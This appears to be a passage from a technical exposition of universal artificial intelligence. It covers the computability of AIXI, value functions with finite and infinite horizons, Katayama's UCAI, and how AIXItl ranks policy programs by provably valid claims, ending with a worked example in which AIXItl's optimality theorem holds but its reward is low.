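The proof that AIXI is not computable works for every universal machine U. If a program computed AIXI's actions, there would be a computable environment μ like the one Lattimore and Hutter used to defeat computable policies. In each cycle, μ gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the program does, and a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first acts differently.

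When AIXI acts in μ, it learns to predict the consequences of its own policy, so the value it expects falls towards 0. But μ has a positive weight in ξ, say $2^{-500}$, and this weight cannot drop because μ has predicted every percept correctly. Deviating would earn the maximum reward in μ, so under ξ it is worth at least $2^{-500}$. Once the expected value of following its policy falls below this number, AIXI has to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

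The argument requires μ to be in AIXI's class of environments, which it is, because that class contains every computable environment. The argument does not apply to an agent that plans with a smaller class if that class excludes the environments that simulate the agent.

### Ties between actions

With a finite lifetime, the value of each action under ξ is limit computable, meaning that an algorithm can produce estimates that converge to it. Comparing these estimates may still never settle on a best action, because two actions can have the same value. If action L is worth 0.5 and action R is worth 0.4, the estimates will put L ahead from some point on. But if both are worth exactly 0.5, the action with the higher estimate may keep changing forever.

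When two actions are equally good, the agent may take either, but the definition still needs a rule for choosing, such as "take L". Applying the rule means establishing that the two values are exactly equal, which no finite stage of the computation can do. It is harder to determine whether two numbers are equal than which of two different numbers is larger, and in Leike and Hutter's analysis this raises the upper bound by one level, to Δ₃ for AIXI with a finite lifetime.

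The computability problem remains for AIμ, which uses the true environment μ instead of ξ. If μ is computable and never stops producing percepts, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but the exact choice of the best action is still only limit computable.

The remedy is to accept any policy whose value is always within a small ε of the best. A program can then keep its current answer until another action's estimated value is higher by more than a small margin. Since the estimates converge, the program eventually stops changing its answer. This lowers the bound by one level, so ε-optimal AIXI with a finite lifetime is limit computable. The designer can also let ε shrink as cycles pass, at any computable rate, so little value is lost.

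An ε-optimal agent is not computable in general. Leike and Hutter construct a universal mixture that gives half of its weight to a special environment whose observations can encode a number n. If the agent then takes action L, it gets a reward of 1/2 from then on. If it takes action R, it gets a reward of 1 if the n-th program halts, and otherwise the environment stops without any further reward. The other environments have too little weight to change which action is better, and the values of L and R always differ by at least 1/8. Any agent within 1/9 of the optimum must therefore take R exactly when the program halts, so a computable version of such an agent would solve the halting problem.

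### An infinite horizon

The second difficulty arises when AIXI has no fixed lifetime and discounts its rewards. In his 2005 book, Hutter defined the value in this case by fixing a final cycle m, calculating the expected reward up to m, and then letting m go to infinity:

$$V=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_k\ldots e_m}\left(\gamma_k r_k+\ldots+\gamma_m r_m\right)\,\xi(e_k\ldots e_m)$$

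Here $\xi(e_k\ldots e_m)$ is the probability of these percepts given the history and the policy's actions. Leike and Hutter call the whole expression the iterative value function. It causes a problem only because ξ includes programs that stop. A future that ends before cycle m contributes nothing to the sum, not even the rewards the agent received before the end, so in the limit only futures that last forever count.

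This can make the agent choose badly by its own standard. Suppose action L gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while action R gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The iterative value of L is 0 because the environment always ends after L. The agent therefore takes R and gets a hundredth of the reward it could have had.

The recursive value function counts each reward with the probability that the agent receives it, whatever happens afterwards:

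$$W=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{i=k}^{\infty}\;\sum_{e_k\ldots e_i}\gamma_i\, r_i\;\xi(e_k\ldots e_i)$$

With this definition the agent takes L. The change also helps with computability. In the iterative version, moving the final cycle later adds rewards but also removes futures that end before it, so the sum can rise or fall. In the recursive version, moving it later never lowers the sum, as long as no reward is negative. W is then a ratio of two quantities that a program can approximate from below, like the conditional form of ξ, so it is limit computable.

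Leike and Hutter leave it to philosophers to say what it means for an environment to stop. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two readings of the missing probability, as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. In their example, a safe action always yields 1, and a risky one yields 2 but ends the interaction half of the time before the reward arrives. With a weight of $2^{-k}$ on cycle k, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, the most common way of repairing ξ, raises the value of the risky policy to 2, which makes it the better one. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches a real chance of death. They show that the recursive value function also follows from treating the missing probability as total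 ignorance.

Leike and Hutter's upper bounds are as follows.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIμ, in an environment that never stops | limit computable (Δ₂) | computable (Δ₁) |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | Δ₃ | limit computable (Δ₂) |
| AIXI with discounting, iterative value | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |
| AIXI with discounting, recursive value | Δ₃ | limit computable (Δ₂) |

### Can a program approximate AIXI's actions?

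Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not limit computable only for the iterative version with an infinite horizon, and only on universal machines built for the purpose, although their abstract states the result without these restrictions. For a finite lifetime, and for the recursive version, their table gives Δ₃ as an upper bound. The lower bounds in these cases show only that AIXI is not computable and that on some machines it is at least as hard as the halting problem, and both are compatible with AIXI being limit computable. For some environments in the class other than ξ, they prove that exact planning is not limit computable even with a finite lifetime, so a method for computing AIXI in the limit would have to use some property particular to ξ.

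Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's output was "still approximable", meaning that the outputs of some algorithm eventually converge to the exact action. This is correct for his agent, which had a finite horizon, whenever one action is strictly best. When there is a tie, the obvious algorithm may alternate between actions forever, though all of those actions are close to optimal. The error is more serious for an agent with an infinite horizon and the iterative value function. On some universal machines, no algorithm converges even to a policy within a fixed distance of the optimum. A version of Hutter's claim does hold for every universal machine if the agent uses the recursive value function instead and only has to be ε-optimal.

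Even where convergence holds, it can be extremely slow. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes a way to approximate a universal mixture by running all programs in parallel and giving each initial string of n bits a share of $2^{-n}$ of the computing time. Even a short, fast program of 20 bits that needs 1,000 steps then finishes only after about a billion steps in total, and each further bit doubles the wait. The time until the whole estimate is accurate also depends on all the slower programs, and no computable function gives an upper bound on it. If such a bound existed, one could run the procedure for that long and stop, which would make the mixture computable.

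Stopping the procedure after a fixed time gives a computable agent that approaches ε-optimal AIXI as the time grows. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike prefers this method to AIXItl, which he calls needlessly complicated. But we cannot tell from convergence alone how good the agent is for any given stopping time.

### Admitting only short and fast environments

A designer who wants a definite budget can limit the programs that model the environment, or the programs that choose the actions. Hutter considered both, a distinction that *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) keeps and many short accounts of his work lose. The first option leaves the structure of AIXI as it is and only shrinks the mixture:

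$$\xi^{tl}(e_1\ldots e_k\mid a_1\ldots a_k)=\sum_{\rho\,:\;\ell(\rho)\le l,\;t(\rho)\le t}2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho(e_1\ldots e_k\mid a_1\ldots a_k)$$

The sum includes only programs ρ that calculate the probabilities of percepts, are at most l bits long and take at most t steps. The agent that plans with this mixture is called AIξ^tl. As l and t grow, the mixture approaches ξ.

If the true environment μ meets both limits, it keeps a weight of at least $2^{-\ell(\mu)}$ in the new mixture, and Hutter expected AIξ^tl to relate to the restricted class as AIXI does to the full one. He thought many problems would fit within the limits. In function minimisation, the agent looks for the lowest point of an unknown function, and the environment is often easy to compute because it only has to evaluate that function. Many classification and sequence prediction problems are similar. He was less hopeful about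 strategic games, where the environment contains an opponent who may be hard to simulate, and about physical systems such as the chemistry of biomolecules.

The time limit also removes hypotheses that AIXI would have found quickly. In the RSA example, the short decryption program has no weight in $\xi^{tl}$ unless $t$ is long enough to factor the key.

The cost of choosing an action follows directly from the action rule. Write h, in this calculation only, for the number of cycles that the agent plans ahead. With |A| possible actions and |E| possible percepts, there are $|A|^h\cdot|E|^h$ possible futures. For each of them the agent may have to run $2^l$ programs for t steps. The computation time per cycle is therefore of the order of

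$$|A|^h\cdot|E|^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t$$

With two actions, four percepts, a horizon of 10 cycles, l = 20 bits and t = 1,000 steps, choosing a single action takes about $10^{18}$ steps, or about 36 years on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. Planning one more cycle ahead multiplies the number of steps by 8, and allowing one more bit in the environment programs doubles it. A 20-bit program is shorter than three letters of ordinary text.

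### Hutter's chess objection

Hutter compared this computation time with that of an agent that knows its environment and plans by brute force. That agent also has to go through $|A|^h\cdot|E|^h$ futures at t steps each, so AIξ^tl takes about $2^l$ times as long. Formally, this is the kind of result he was looking for, because one agent does as well as any specialist in the class and takes longer only by a constant factor.

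He rejected it because the specialists are too weak. Applied to chess, the result means that AIξ^tl, given $2^l$ times as much computation, is superior to any player that searches the game tree by brute force. Even ignoring this factor, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poor chess. If each side has about 30 legal moves, looking four moves ahead for both sides involves about 650 billion lines of play, and a computer a thousand times faster could look about one move further ahead.

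Good chess programs avoid most of this search. They abandon unpromising lines, judge positions without playing them out, and reuse work from earlier moves. Raising l and t does not give AIξ^tl these shortcuts, because higher limits only admit more programs as models of the opponent, and the planning remains exhaustive. Hutter considered reusing earlier work especially important and doubted that any practically interesting AI system does without it.

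The objection is weaker for sequence prediction. A predictor of bits looks one cycle ahead and has two actions and two percepts, so choosing the best prediction takes at most about twice as long as calculating the probabilities. The class that AIξ^tl competes with then includes every prediction program that stays within the length limit and half the time limit and does not reuse earlier work. Limiting the environments is therefore nearly equivalent to limiting the agents in prediction, but not in problems where actions have consequences further ahead.

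### Two agents under one name

AIXItl limits its policies to length l and time t and selects among them with the help of proofs. Hutter's optimality theorem concerns this agent. Short descriptions often present AIXItl as AIXI with its hypotheses limited in the same way, but that describes AIξ^tl, which Hutter found practically useless. In chess, AIξ^tl runs programs that model the opponent, while AIXItl runs programs that play the game.

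The mistake is easy to make because Hutter's notation changed. The abstract of Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the name AIξ^tl for an agent "superior to any other time t and space l bounded agent", with a computation time of the order of $t\cdot 2^l$. By 2003 he used AIξ^tl for the agent with the restricted mixture and AIXItl for the one in the theorem. The quickest way to tell which agent a text describes is to check the computation time. The agent with the restricted mixture needs a factor of $|A|^h\cdot|E|^h$ for planning, which does not appear in the time per cycle in Hutter's theorem.

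### Languages whose programs always halt

There are other ways to make the mixture computable besides limiting length and time. Katayama (2019), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, a revision of a 2018 paper, names three obstacles: an environment program can enter an infinite loop, there are infinitely many programs to add up, and the calculation uses real numbers, which have infinitely many digits. In AIξ^tl, the time limit stops infinite loops and the length limit makes the sum finite. If all rewards are fractions, the calculation no longer needs real numbers, and a program can detect ties exactly.

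Katayama's alternative, Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI), replaces Turing machines with a programming language in which every program halts. One example is a typed lambda calculus, whose rules for combining functions prevent endless computation. The environment as a whole may still run forever, but it must finish its response in each cycle. Programs can be any length, and their running time has no fixed limit.

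Infinitely many programs remain in the sum, but this is the easiest of the three obstacles to overcome. Suppose the agent has run a finite set of programs with a total weight of 0.999 and has an output from each. The remaining programs together weigh 0.001, so if the total future reward is at most 1, the error in an action's value is at most 0.001. This reasoning fails for Turing machines because a short program with a large weight may still be running, and nobody can tell whether it will ever produce an output.

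Katayama uses this to prove his first theorem, that if every program in the language halts, a program can calculate each action's value to any requested precision. This is stronger than limit computability because digits that the agent has calculated never change. To guarantee this, Katayama writes numbers in binary with the digits −1, 0 and 1, so that a later carry cannot alter an earlier digit.

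Even with the theorem, comparing the values of two actions digit by digit never ends if the values are exactly equal. Katayama points out that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that also picks the action with the highest real-valued estimate, has the same problem in principle. People who use Q-learning stop the comparison at some precision.

His second theorem deals with ties by changing the prior slightly. It reduces each program's weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ by an independent random fraction of at most, say, $2^{-64}$. For every action b and every history, the language contains a "buddy environment" that rewards b and punishes every other action, like those that made every policy Pareto optimal. Its randomised weight affects the value of b differently from the values of the other actions, so exact ties have probability zero. The agent's choice of action is therefore computable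 with probability 1, given an ideal source of random bits. The proof needs a language that can express "if … then … else", which the buddy environments use.

The argument against a computable AIXI does not apply to UCAI, because UCAI considers a smaller class of environments. An adversarial environment would have to simulate UCAI, and so run every program in the language. A language whose programs all halt cannot contain its own interpreter, so this environment lies outside the class. Katayama argues that the restriction is not a real loss, because it is unreasonable to expect the world to finish an arbitrary Turing machine computation within one cycle, and a halting program can still carry out such a computation one step per cycle.

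"More powerful than AIXItl" in Katayama's title refers to the class of environments. A halting language can simulate a Turing machine with any fixed time limit, and UCAI has no limit on program length, so its class is broader. Katayama also uses the name AIXItl for the agent that limits environment programs, and compares UCAI with that agent, not the agent in Hutter's theorem.

Neither theorem bounds the time UCAI takes to choose an action. If two values first differ in their seventieth digit, the agent may have to calculate all seventy digits. It also still plans by going through every possible future. Katayama argues that UCAI would also have the advantage under a deadline. It runs long programs only when the short ones don't settle the choice, and if time runs out, it can pick at random among the actions still tied. This may often save work, but he concedes that how much is unpredictable,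 and he offers no proof that UCAI would collect more reward than AIξ^tl in the same computing time.

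## How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl considers only policy programs p that have at most l bits and take at most t steps per cycle, but it still judges them by their value under the full mixture ξ, which includes environment programs of any length and running time. Hutter wanted an agent that needs only t steps per cycle and is at least as good as every other agent with that limit. He thought that such an agent might not exist, so he settled for one that takes a fixed multiple of t. With that much time, an agent can run every program of at most l bits in each cycle and take the best of the actions they output.

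Hutter compares the old idea of running all short programs to monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually types Shakespeare. The difficulty is picking out the right program, and he regards his rule for doing this as the crucial part of the construction. He calls AIXItl a "best vote" algorithm because a single program determines each action. AIξ^tl, the agent with the restricted mixture, works more like a weighted majority, since all of its environment programs contribute to every decision.

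### The difficulty of ranking policies

The natural measure of a policy program p is the score that AIXI's own ranking of policies uses, its value under ξ from the current history h:

$$V^{p}_{\xi}(h)=\sum_{q\text{ fits }h}2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}(h)$$

As before, $V^{pq}(h)$ is the reward that p collects in environment q from now on. The sum is as uncomputable as ξ, which is why AIXItl is needed. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, also considers calculating the values with a computable version of ξ, but finds the approximation too crude for the time available.

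Like AIXI's action rule, the formula does not divide by the total weight of the programs that fit the history h. The values therefore shrink as h grows and rules out programs. If the remaining programs have a total weight of one millionth, no policy can have a value above one millionth of the maximum reward still to come.

### Claims and valid approximations

Hutter's solution is to make each program supply an estimate of its own value. In every cycle, p prints an action a together with a number w, its claim, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim. This rule would be useless on its own, since a program of a few bits can print a huge number next to an arbitrary action. Hutter therefore requires that a program never claim more than its true value. He calls such a program a valid approximation and writes VA(p) for the statement that p is one. In the notation used here,

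$$\mathrm{VA}(p)\;:\Longleftrightarrow\;\forall k\;\;\forall h=a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}:\quad p(h)=(w,a)\;\Rightarrow\; w\le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)$$

For every cycle k and every history h that could precede it, if p outputs the claim w and the action a in response to h, then w is at most the value of p under ξ from h onwards.

The condition restricts a program's claims but not its actions. A program that always claims 0 is valid however badly it acts, because a sum of non-negative rewards cannot be less than 0. This is one reason Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative. Katayama points out that only AIXItl needs this assumption. A program that never prints anything is also valid, since it makes no claims.

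VA(p) also covers histories that p would never have produced. Suppose p would have taken L in cycle 3, but AIXItl was following another program and took R. From cycle 4 on, p has to propose actions and make claims for a history that contains R. AIXI's ranking of whole policies could include only programs that agree with the history so far. If programs can be any length, this rules out no future behaviour, because every program that disagrees with the history has a counterpart that agrees with it and acts identically from now on. But the counterpart may need extra bits to reproduce the past actions, which could take it over the limit l. AIXItl therefore compares all admitted programs in every cycle, including those that would have acted differently before. It gives them its actual past actions as input, whereas a program that agrees with the history can work out its own past actions from the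 percepts.

AIXItl admits p only if VA(p) has a formal proof of at most l_P bits. Testing cannot establish VA(p), because there are far too many histories to try and the value on the right-hand side is uncomputable for each of them, whereas a proof can cover all histories at once. A formal proof is a list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. The axioms have to be strong enough to describe Turing machines and the mixture ξ.

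Some proofs of this kind are easy. Suppose p contains a copy of a 10-bit environment program q. As long as q fits the history, p calculates and follows the best course of action in q, and its claimed value is 1/1024 of the reward it would collect there. If 50 units of reward remain in q, the claimed value is about 0.049. Once a percept contradicts q, the claimed value is 0. Whether or not q is the true environment, p is valid because its value under ξ is a sum of non-negative terms, and the term for q alone equals the claimed value.

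A policy can also claim the weight of environment programs that are too slow to run. Hutter mentions tasks such as computing the digits of π, for which there are short, slow programs and long, fast ones. Suppose an environment has a slow program of 20 bits and an equivalent fast one of 60 bits. A policy that uses only the fast program can claim a weight of $2^{-60}$. If a proof shows that the two programs are equivalent, the policy can plan with the fast one and claim the slow one's weight of $2^{-20}$, which is about a trillion times larger.

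### The algorithm

AIXItl needs three numbers, l, t and l_P, and a choice of axioms. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Generate every string of l_P bits and check whether it encodes a proof of VA(p) for some program p. Keep each program for which there is such a proof.
2. Discard the programs that are longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on each remaining program. If the program has not printed a claim and an action after t steps in a cycle, stop it and enter a claim of 0 with an arbitrary action.
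4. Start with cycle k = 1.
5. Run every program on the current history. After the first cycle, add the latest action and percept to its input and let it continue its earlier computation.
6. Find the program with the highest claim.
7. Take the action that this program proposes.
8. Receive the percept $e_k$.
9. Increase k by 1 and return to step 5.

The agent runs the proof search only once, before its first action. It searches through proofs instead of programs because there are finitely many strings of l_P bits, whereas no general method can determine whether a given program has a proof at all. The limit l_P has to be larger than l because the last formula in a proof of VA(p) contains the text of p. Hutter expects it to be much larger, which makes this search the part of the algorithm that takes the most computation.

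In step 5, the programs keep their memory from one cycle to the next, so a chess program can store its analysis of a position and extend it after the opponent's reply. AIXItl can therefore use programs that work like practical chess programs, which answers Hutter's chess objection to AIξ^tl.

### One cycle with four programs

Suppose the agent can take action L or R, and four programs A, B, C and D each have at most l bits. For readability, we scale all values by a common factor so that the highest conceivable value from the current history is 1.

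| Program | Proof of VA within l_P bits | Printed within t steps | Claim that counts | Proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.3 and L | 0.3 | L |
| B | yes | 0.5 and R | 0.5 | R |
| C | no | never runs | none | none |
| D | yes | nothing | 0 | arbitrary |

If AIXItl ran C, C would output a claim of 0.9 and the action L. C's true value from this history is 0.2, so VA(C) is false. If the axioms prove only true statements, VA(C) has no proof, so step 1 removed C before the first cycle. Step 1 would also have removed C if it had overclaimed on just one history, even one that never occurs. A program that takes the same actions as C but always claims 0 is valid and could enter the comparison, but AIXItl would follow it only if no other program claimed more than 0.

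D has a proof, so AIXItl runs it. D would print a claim of 0.6 if it had twice as much time, but AIXItl stops it after t steps and records its claim as 0. The highest remaining claim is B's 0.5, so AIXItl takes action R.

The environment returns a percept, and A, B and D receive it together with the action R. A had proposed L but must now continue from R. If A's next claim is 0.4 and B's is 0.35, AIXItl takes A's proposed action, because the choice depends only on the current claims. A claim is only a lower bound on the true value, so AIXItl would have followed B in the first cycle even if A's true value had been 0.7. This limitation carries over to the optimality theorem.

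The timer can also undermine a valid claim from an earlier cycle. Suppose that in the previous cycle D quickly claimed 0.6 for an action that yields reward only if D completes a long calculation in the current cycle. The claim is true if D has unlimited time, which is what the proof found in step 1 assumes. AIXItl follows D because of this claim, then stops it before it can finish the calculation. AIXItl may have passed over a program that claimed 0.5 and could have achieved it. One remedy is to build the timer into each program before the proof search, so that the proof applies to the program as AIXItl will run it.

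### Provable claims close to the optimum

The rule would pick actions arbitrarily if the only valid programs with short proofs were those with a claimed value of 0. Hutter rules out this case in principle by showing how to construct programs $p_1, p_2, p_3, \ldots$ whose claimed values approach $V^{*}_{\xi}(h)$, the highest value that any policy has under ξ from history h.

The construction depends on $V^{*}_{\xi}(h)$ being lower semicomputable, which means a program can approach it with estimates that never fall. The program runs all environment programs in parallel on all possible sequences of actions and lists the environments whose responses it has found. It can then work out the best plan for the environments on the list. When it adds another environment, every plan keeps its expected reward and may gain some, so the value of the best plan cannot fall. This is a second reason for excluding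 negative rewards, since with them a newly found environment could lower the total.

Hutter's program $p_i$ stops this process after $i$ steps. It then outputs the first action of the best plan found so far, with that plan's value as its claim. If the optimal value is 0.6, the estimate might reach 0.2 after a thousand steps, 0.5 after a million and 0.59 after a trillion. All three are safe claims because none exceeds the optimal value.

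An estimate that can both rise and fall would not work, because it might be too high when stopped at step i. Estimates of the conditional probabilities under ξ can rise and fall because these probabilities are ratios, so Hutter leaves out the division by the total weight.

Hutter's sketch needs one more detail, because VA(p) requires that the claim not exceed the value of $p_i$ itself. An estimate that approaches $V^{*}_{\xi}$ from below is only guaranteed not to exceed the optimal value, which can differ from the value of $p_i$ if $p_i$ starts a fresh search in every cycle. The history grows each cycle, so i steps may cover fewer environments, and $p_i$ may fail to carry out the plan behind its earlier claim. With a fixed lifetime, $p_i$ can avoid this by using the same finite list of environments in every cycle. The list contains the environments whose responses $p_i$ can work out up to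 the end of the agent's life in i steps. $p_i$ then always continues its own plan, and its claim equals the reward this plan earns in the listed environments. Unlisted environments can only add to its value, so the claim never exceeds that value.

The programs $p_i$ differ only in the number i, which takes about 20 bits for a million and 40 bits for a trillion. A single general argument proves VA($p_i$) for every i, so the proofs hardly grow either. But $p_i$ runs for at least i steps, so a better claim among these programs mainly requires a larger t. These programs guarantee that good claims exist, but they plan by the same exhaustive search that made AIξ^tl unattractive. AIXItl becomes more interesting if some cleverer program can justify equally high claims in less time.

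Hutter notes that the approximation is not uniform in k, so a given $p_i$ may come close to the optimum in early cycles and fall far short in later ones. He considers this harmless because AIXItl can switch to a different program in every cycle.

### Programs that check their own claims

One can also admit programs that check each claim when they make it, rather than proving in advance that p never overclaims. In Hutter's description, such a program may search on its work tape for a proof that its claim is correct for the current history, or it may calculate the claim in a way that makes its correctness evident. If it cannot guarantee the claim, it prints 0.

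Such a program can choose its actions by any method, including rules of thumb nobody can analyse. Suppose a chess program selects a move by heuristics and estimates its value at 0.7. It then uses the rest of its t steps to try to justify that number, and prints 0.7 if it succeeds or 0 if it fails. A proof of VA(p) only has to cover the checking routine, however complicated the heuristics are. Hutter concludes that these programs are a special case of his original scheme, because their proofs are easy to find from how the programs work.

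VA(p) is most clearly provable when p checks its claims by adding up the rewards in environments it has run. It is less clearly provable when p relies on proofs in the same formal system that AIXItl uses, because a proof of VA(p) then has to show that whatever the system proves about p's claims is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this strength cannot prove even its own consistency, so it cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. A program can avoid the problem by checking its claims in a weaker system that AIXItl's axioms can prove to be sound.

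Checking in every cycle also means that some of the work is done while the agent is running instead of during setup. The check only has to cover the history that has occurred, whereas a general proof has to cover every possible history. But p must complete the check and choose its action within the same t steps. If it runs out of time for the check, its claim is 0, however good its action is.

Hutter thinks the way AIXItl proposes and justifies actions resembles human thinking. People also consider several possible actions, estimate the consequences as well as they can in limited time, and choose the action they rate highest, but they do this without rigorous proofs or going through every possible behaviour. Hutter considers AIXItl slower than human thinking but no worse in the quality of its actions. This comparison assumes that good actions come with provable estimates, which people rarely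 have for their own decisions.

### Changes between 2000 and 2007

Hutter first presented the algorithm in an April 2000 report, and its nine steps stayed essentially the same in later versions. That report gives the formula for VA(p) and asserts that provably valid programs with good claims exist, but does not explain how to construct them. A shorter paper from December 2000 calls the claim a "rating" and describes VA(p) only in words. It also adds to step 5 that each program continues its computation from the previous cycle. Hutter's text, written in January 2003 and published in 2007, adds the construction of the programs $p_i$.

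The versions also differ on whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow. In December 2000, Hutter listed this as a property of the algorithm, with only t and l going to infinity. In the later text, he expects it to hold "in some sense" and lets l_P go to infinity as well. l_P must grow because there are only finitely many proofs of at most l_P bits. If it stays fixed, AIXItl eventually has no new programs to admit, so increasing t and l further doesn't raise the highest claim.

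The programs $p_i$ give the expectation a definite meaning as all three limits grow. Suppose the limits are large enough to admit a program whose claim is within 0.01 of the optimal value. The program that AIXItl follows claims at least as high a value, and its claim is valid, so its action must be the first step of a plan whose value is within 0.01 of optimal. But AIXItl's actions need not converge to AIXI's, because of the problem with ties that Leike and Hutter found in computing AIXI.

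## What the AIXItl theorem guarantees

Hutter's optimality theorem guarantees that AIXItl ranks at least as high as every program that meets its three limits. The ranking compares the claims that programs print, and following the highest claim does not always lead to the highest reward.

### The theorem and its proof

Write $w^{p}(h)$ for the claim that program p prints after history h. Hutter calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p' if p claims at least as much as p' on every history:

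$$p\succeq^{c}p'\;:\Longleftrightarrow\;\forall k\;\;\forall h=a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}:\quad w^{p}(h)\ge w^{p'}(h)$$

This effective intelligence order leaves many pairs of programs unranked. In the earlier example with four programs, B claimed more than A in the first cycle (0.5 against 0.3) but less in the next (0.35 against 0.4), so neither ranks above the other. If the number of cycles is unlimited, a search through histories can refute $p\succeq^{c}p'$ by finding one on which p claims less than p', but it can never confirm the relation.

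The theorem concerns any program p that has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits. For every such p,

$$\text{AIXI}tl\succeq^{c}p$$

The theorem also gives the length and running time of AIXItl's own program. The length is of order $\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P)$, because the program consists of a fixed text and the three limits. The running time is of order $l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P}$ before the first action and of order $2^l\cdot t$ in each cycle.

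The order applies only to programs that print claims, but AIXItl as described outputs only an action. The natural reading is that AIXItl's claim is the claim of the program it selects, which is the highest claim in the pool.

With this reading, the proof is short. Let p be any program that meets the three limits. The proof search finds the proof of VA(p), AIXItl does not discard p for its length, and the timer never interrupts p. AIXItl therefore runs p on every history and includes p's claim among those it compares. AIXItl's own claim is the highest of these, so it is at least as large as p's on every history, as the theorem states.

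The proof doesn't refer to the environment or the rewards, or use the fact that the claims are valid. The theorem would therefore still be true if the designer picked inconsistent axioms by mistake. Every statement would then have a proof, including VA(p) for programs that print enormous numbers next to arbitrary actions. If l_P were large enough to allow these proofs, AIXItl would follow whichever program printed the largest number.

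If the axioms are sound, validity guarantees that a selected program's value is at least as high as its claim, which the theorem does not include. For example, if AIXItl selects program p with a claim of 0.5, then p has a value of at least 0.5 under ξ from the current history onwards. AIXItl's expected reward would therefore be at least as high as every claim in the pool if it left p in control until the end of its life and the timer never stopped p, but AIXItl makes a new selection in the next cycle.

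### Claims and rewards

AIXI's own guarantee, as Genewein and colleagues state it, concerns expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter also defined an order of this kind, in which p ranks above p' if its value under ξ is at least as high on every history. He introduced the effective order as one that could be interpreted as an approximation to this order, with claimed values replacing the incomputable ones.

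The effective order can disagree with the order of true values even when every claim is valid. Suppose that on every history, one program has a true value of 0.9 and claims 0.1, while another has a true value of 0.2 and claims 0.2. The second program ranks higher in the effective order but lower in the order of true values. Two programs that always take the same actions, and so earn the same reward, can also rank differently because one claims less. Hutter acknowledges that the effective order ranks valid programs by both the quality of their outputs and their ability to justify them.

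Hutter's summaries are not always so careful. In the December 2000 version, he writes that the algorithm "has always higher rating" than any program within the limits, which is close to the mathematics, although "at least as high" would be exact. In the later paper, he writes that AIXItl "can do every job as well as the best" agent of bounded length and time, apart from the extra computation. He also writes that if a computable solution to some AI problem exists, then AIXItl is roughly such a solution. These last two statements are about performance, and deriving them from the theorem would require knowing that AIXItl receives its claimed reward.

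AIXItl is not always a valid approximation, even though it combines valid programs. If it were, this step would be easy, because its expected reward under ξ would be at least its own initial claim, which is at least as high as the initial claim of every admitted program.

### A game of two cycles

Hutter gives no numerical example of this gap, but a game of two cycles is enough to construct one. In cycle 1 the agent takes action A or B. B pays 0.5 at once and nothing afterwards. A pays nothing at once, but it allows the agent to take x or z in cycle 2, where x pays 1 and z pays 0.1. For simplicity, let this environment carry all the weight in ξ, so that the value of a policy is just the reward it collects here. (A universal mixture could give this environment 99.9% of the weight, and the example would work with slightly lower claims.)

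The pool contains three programs:

| Program | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2, after A | Cycle 2, after B | Total if it acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | claims 1, takes A | claims 0, takes x | claims 0 | 1 |
| p2 | claims 0, takes A | claims 0.1, takes z | claims 0 | 0.1 |
| p3 | claims 0.5, takes B | claims 0, takes z | claims 0 | 0.5 |
| AIXItl | claims 1, takes A | claims 0.1, takes z | claims 0 | 0.1 |

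All three programs are valid. In cycle 1, p1 claims 1 and would collect 1 by taking A and then x. In cycle 2 it claims 0, which is far too low, but validity only rules out claims that are too high. p2 claims 0.1 when it is about to collect 0.1, and p3 claims the 0.5 that it gets from B.

In cycle 1, p1 makes the highest claim, so AIXItl follows it and takes A. In cycle 2, p1 claims 0 and p2 claims 0.1, so AIXItl follows p2, takes z and finishes with a total of 0.1. It would have earned 0.5 by following p3 throughout, or 1 by following p1 throughout. If the reward for z and p2's claim were both 0.001, AIXItl would finish with 0.001, and the other two totals would stay the same.

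The theorem holds in this game because AIXItl's claim is at least as high as every other program's on each of the three possible histories. The order compares AIXItl and p3 after the same history, but the rewards they collect depend on the histories they produce, which differ. When p3 acts alone, it never reaches the situation after A, where AIXItl loses most of the available reward.

AIXItl is not a valid approximation here because its claimed value at the start is 1 and it collects 0.1. If VA is false for an AIXItl, sound axioms cannot prove it, so an AIXItl with much higher limits does not admit the smaller one as a candidate, even though the smaller one's program is short.

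VA allows p1 to claim 0 just before it would collect 1, because VA limits claims only from above. Such a low claim may seem strange, but it can also arise for ordinary reasons. Suppose a chess program checks its claims in every cycle. It finds a sacrifice, verifies in time that the resulting attack wins, and claims a high value. After the opponent's reply, it still finds the right move, but the check takes longer than t steps, so it prints 0. Another program, which can prove a small claim for a defensive move, then takes over and has to play on without the sacrificed piece.

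The example also shows that raising the limits can lower the reward. Without p1 in the pool, AIXItl would follow p3 and receive a total reward of 0.5. If p1 is one bit longer than l, raising l by one bit adds p1 to the pool and reduces the total to 0.1, while AIXItl's claimed value in cycle 1 rises from 0.5 to 1.

### Continuing another program's strategy

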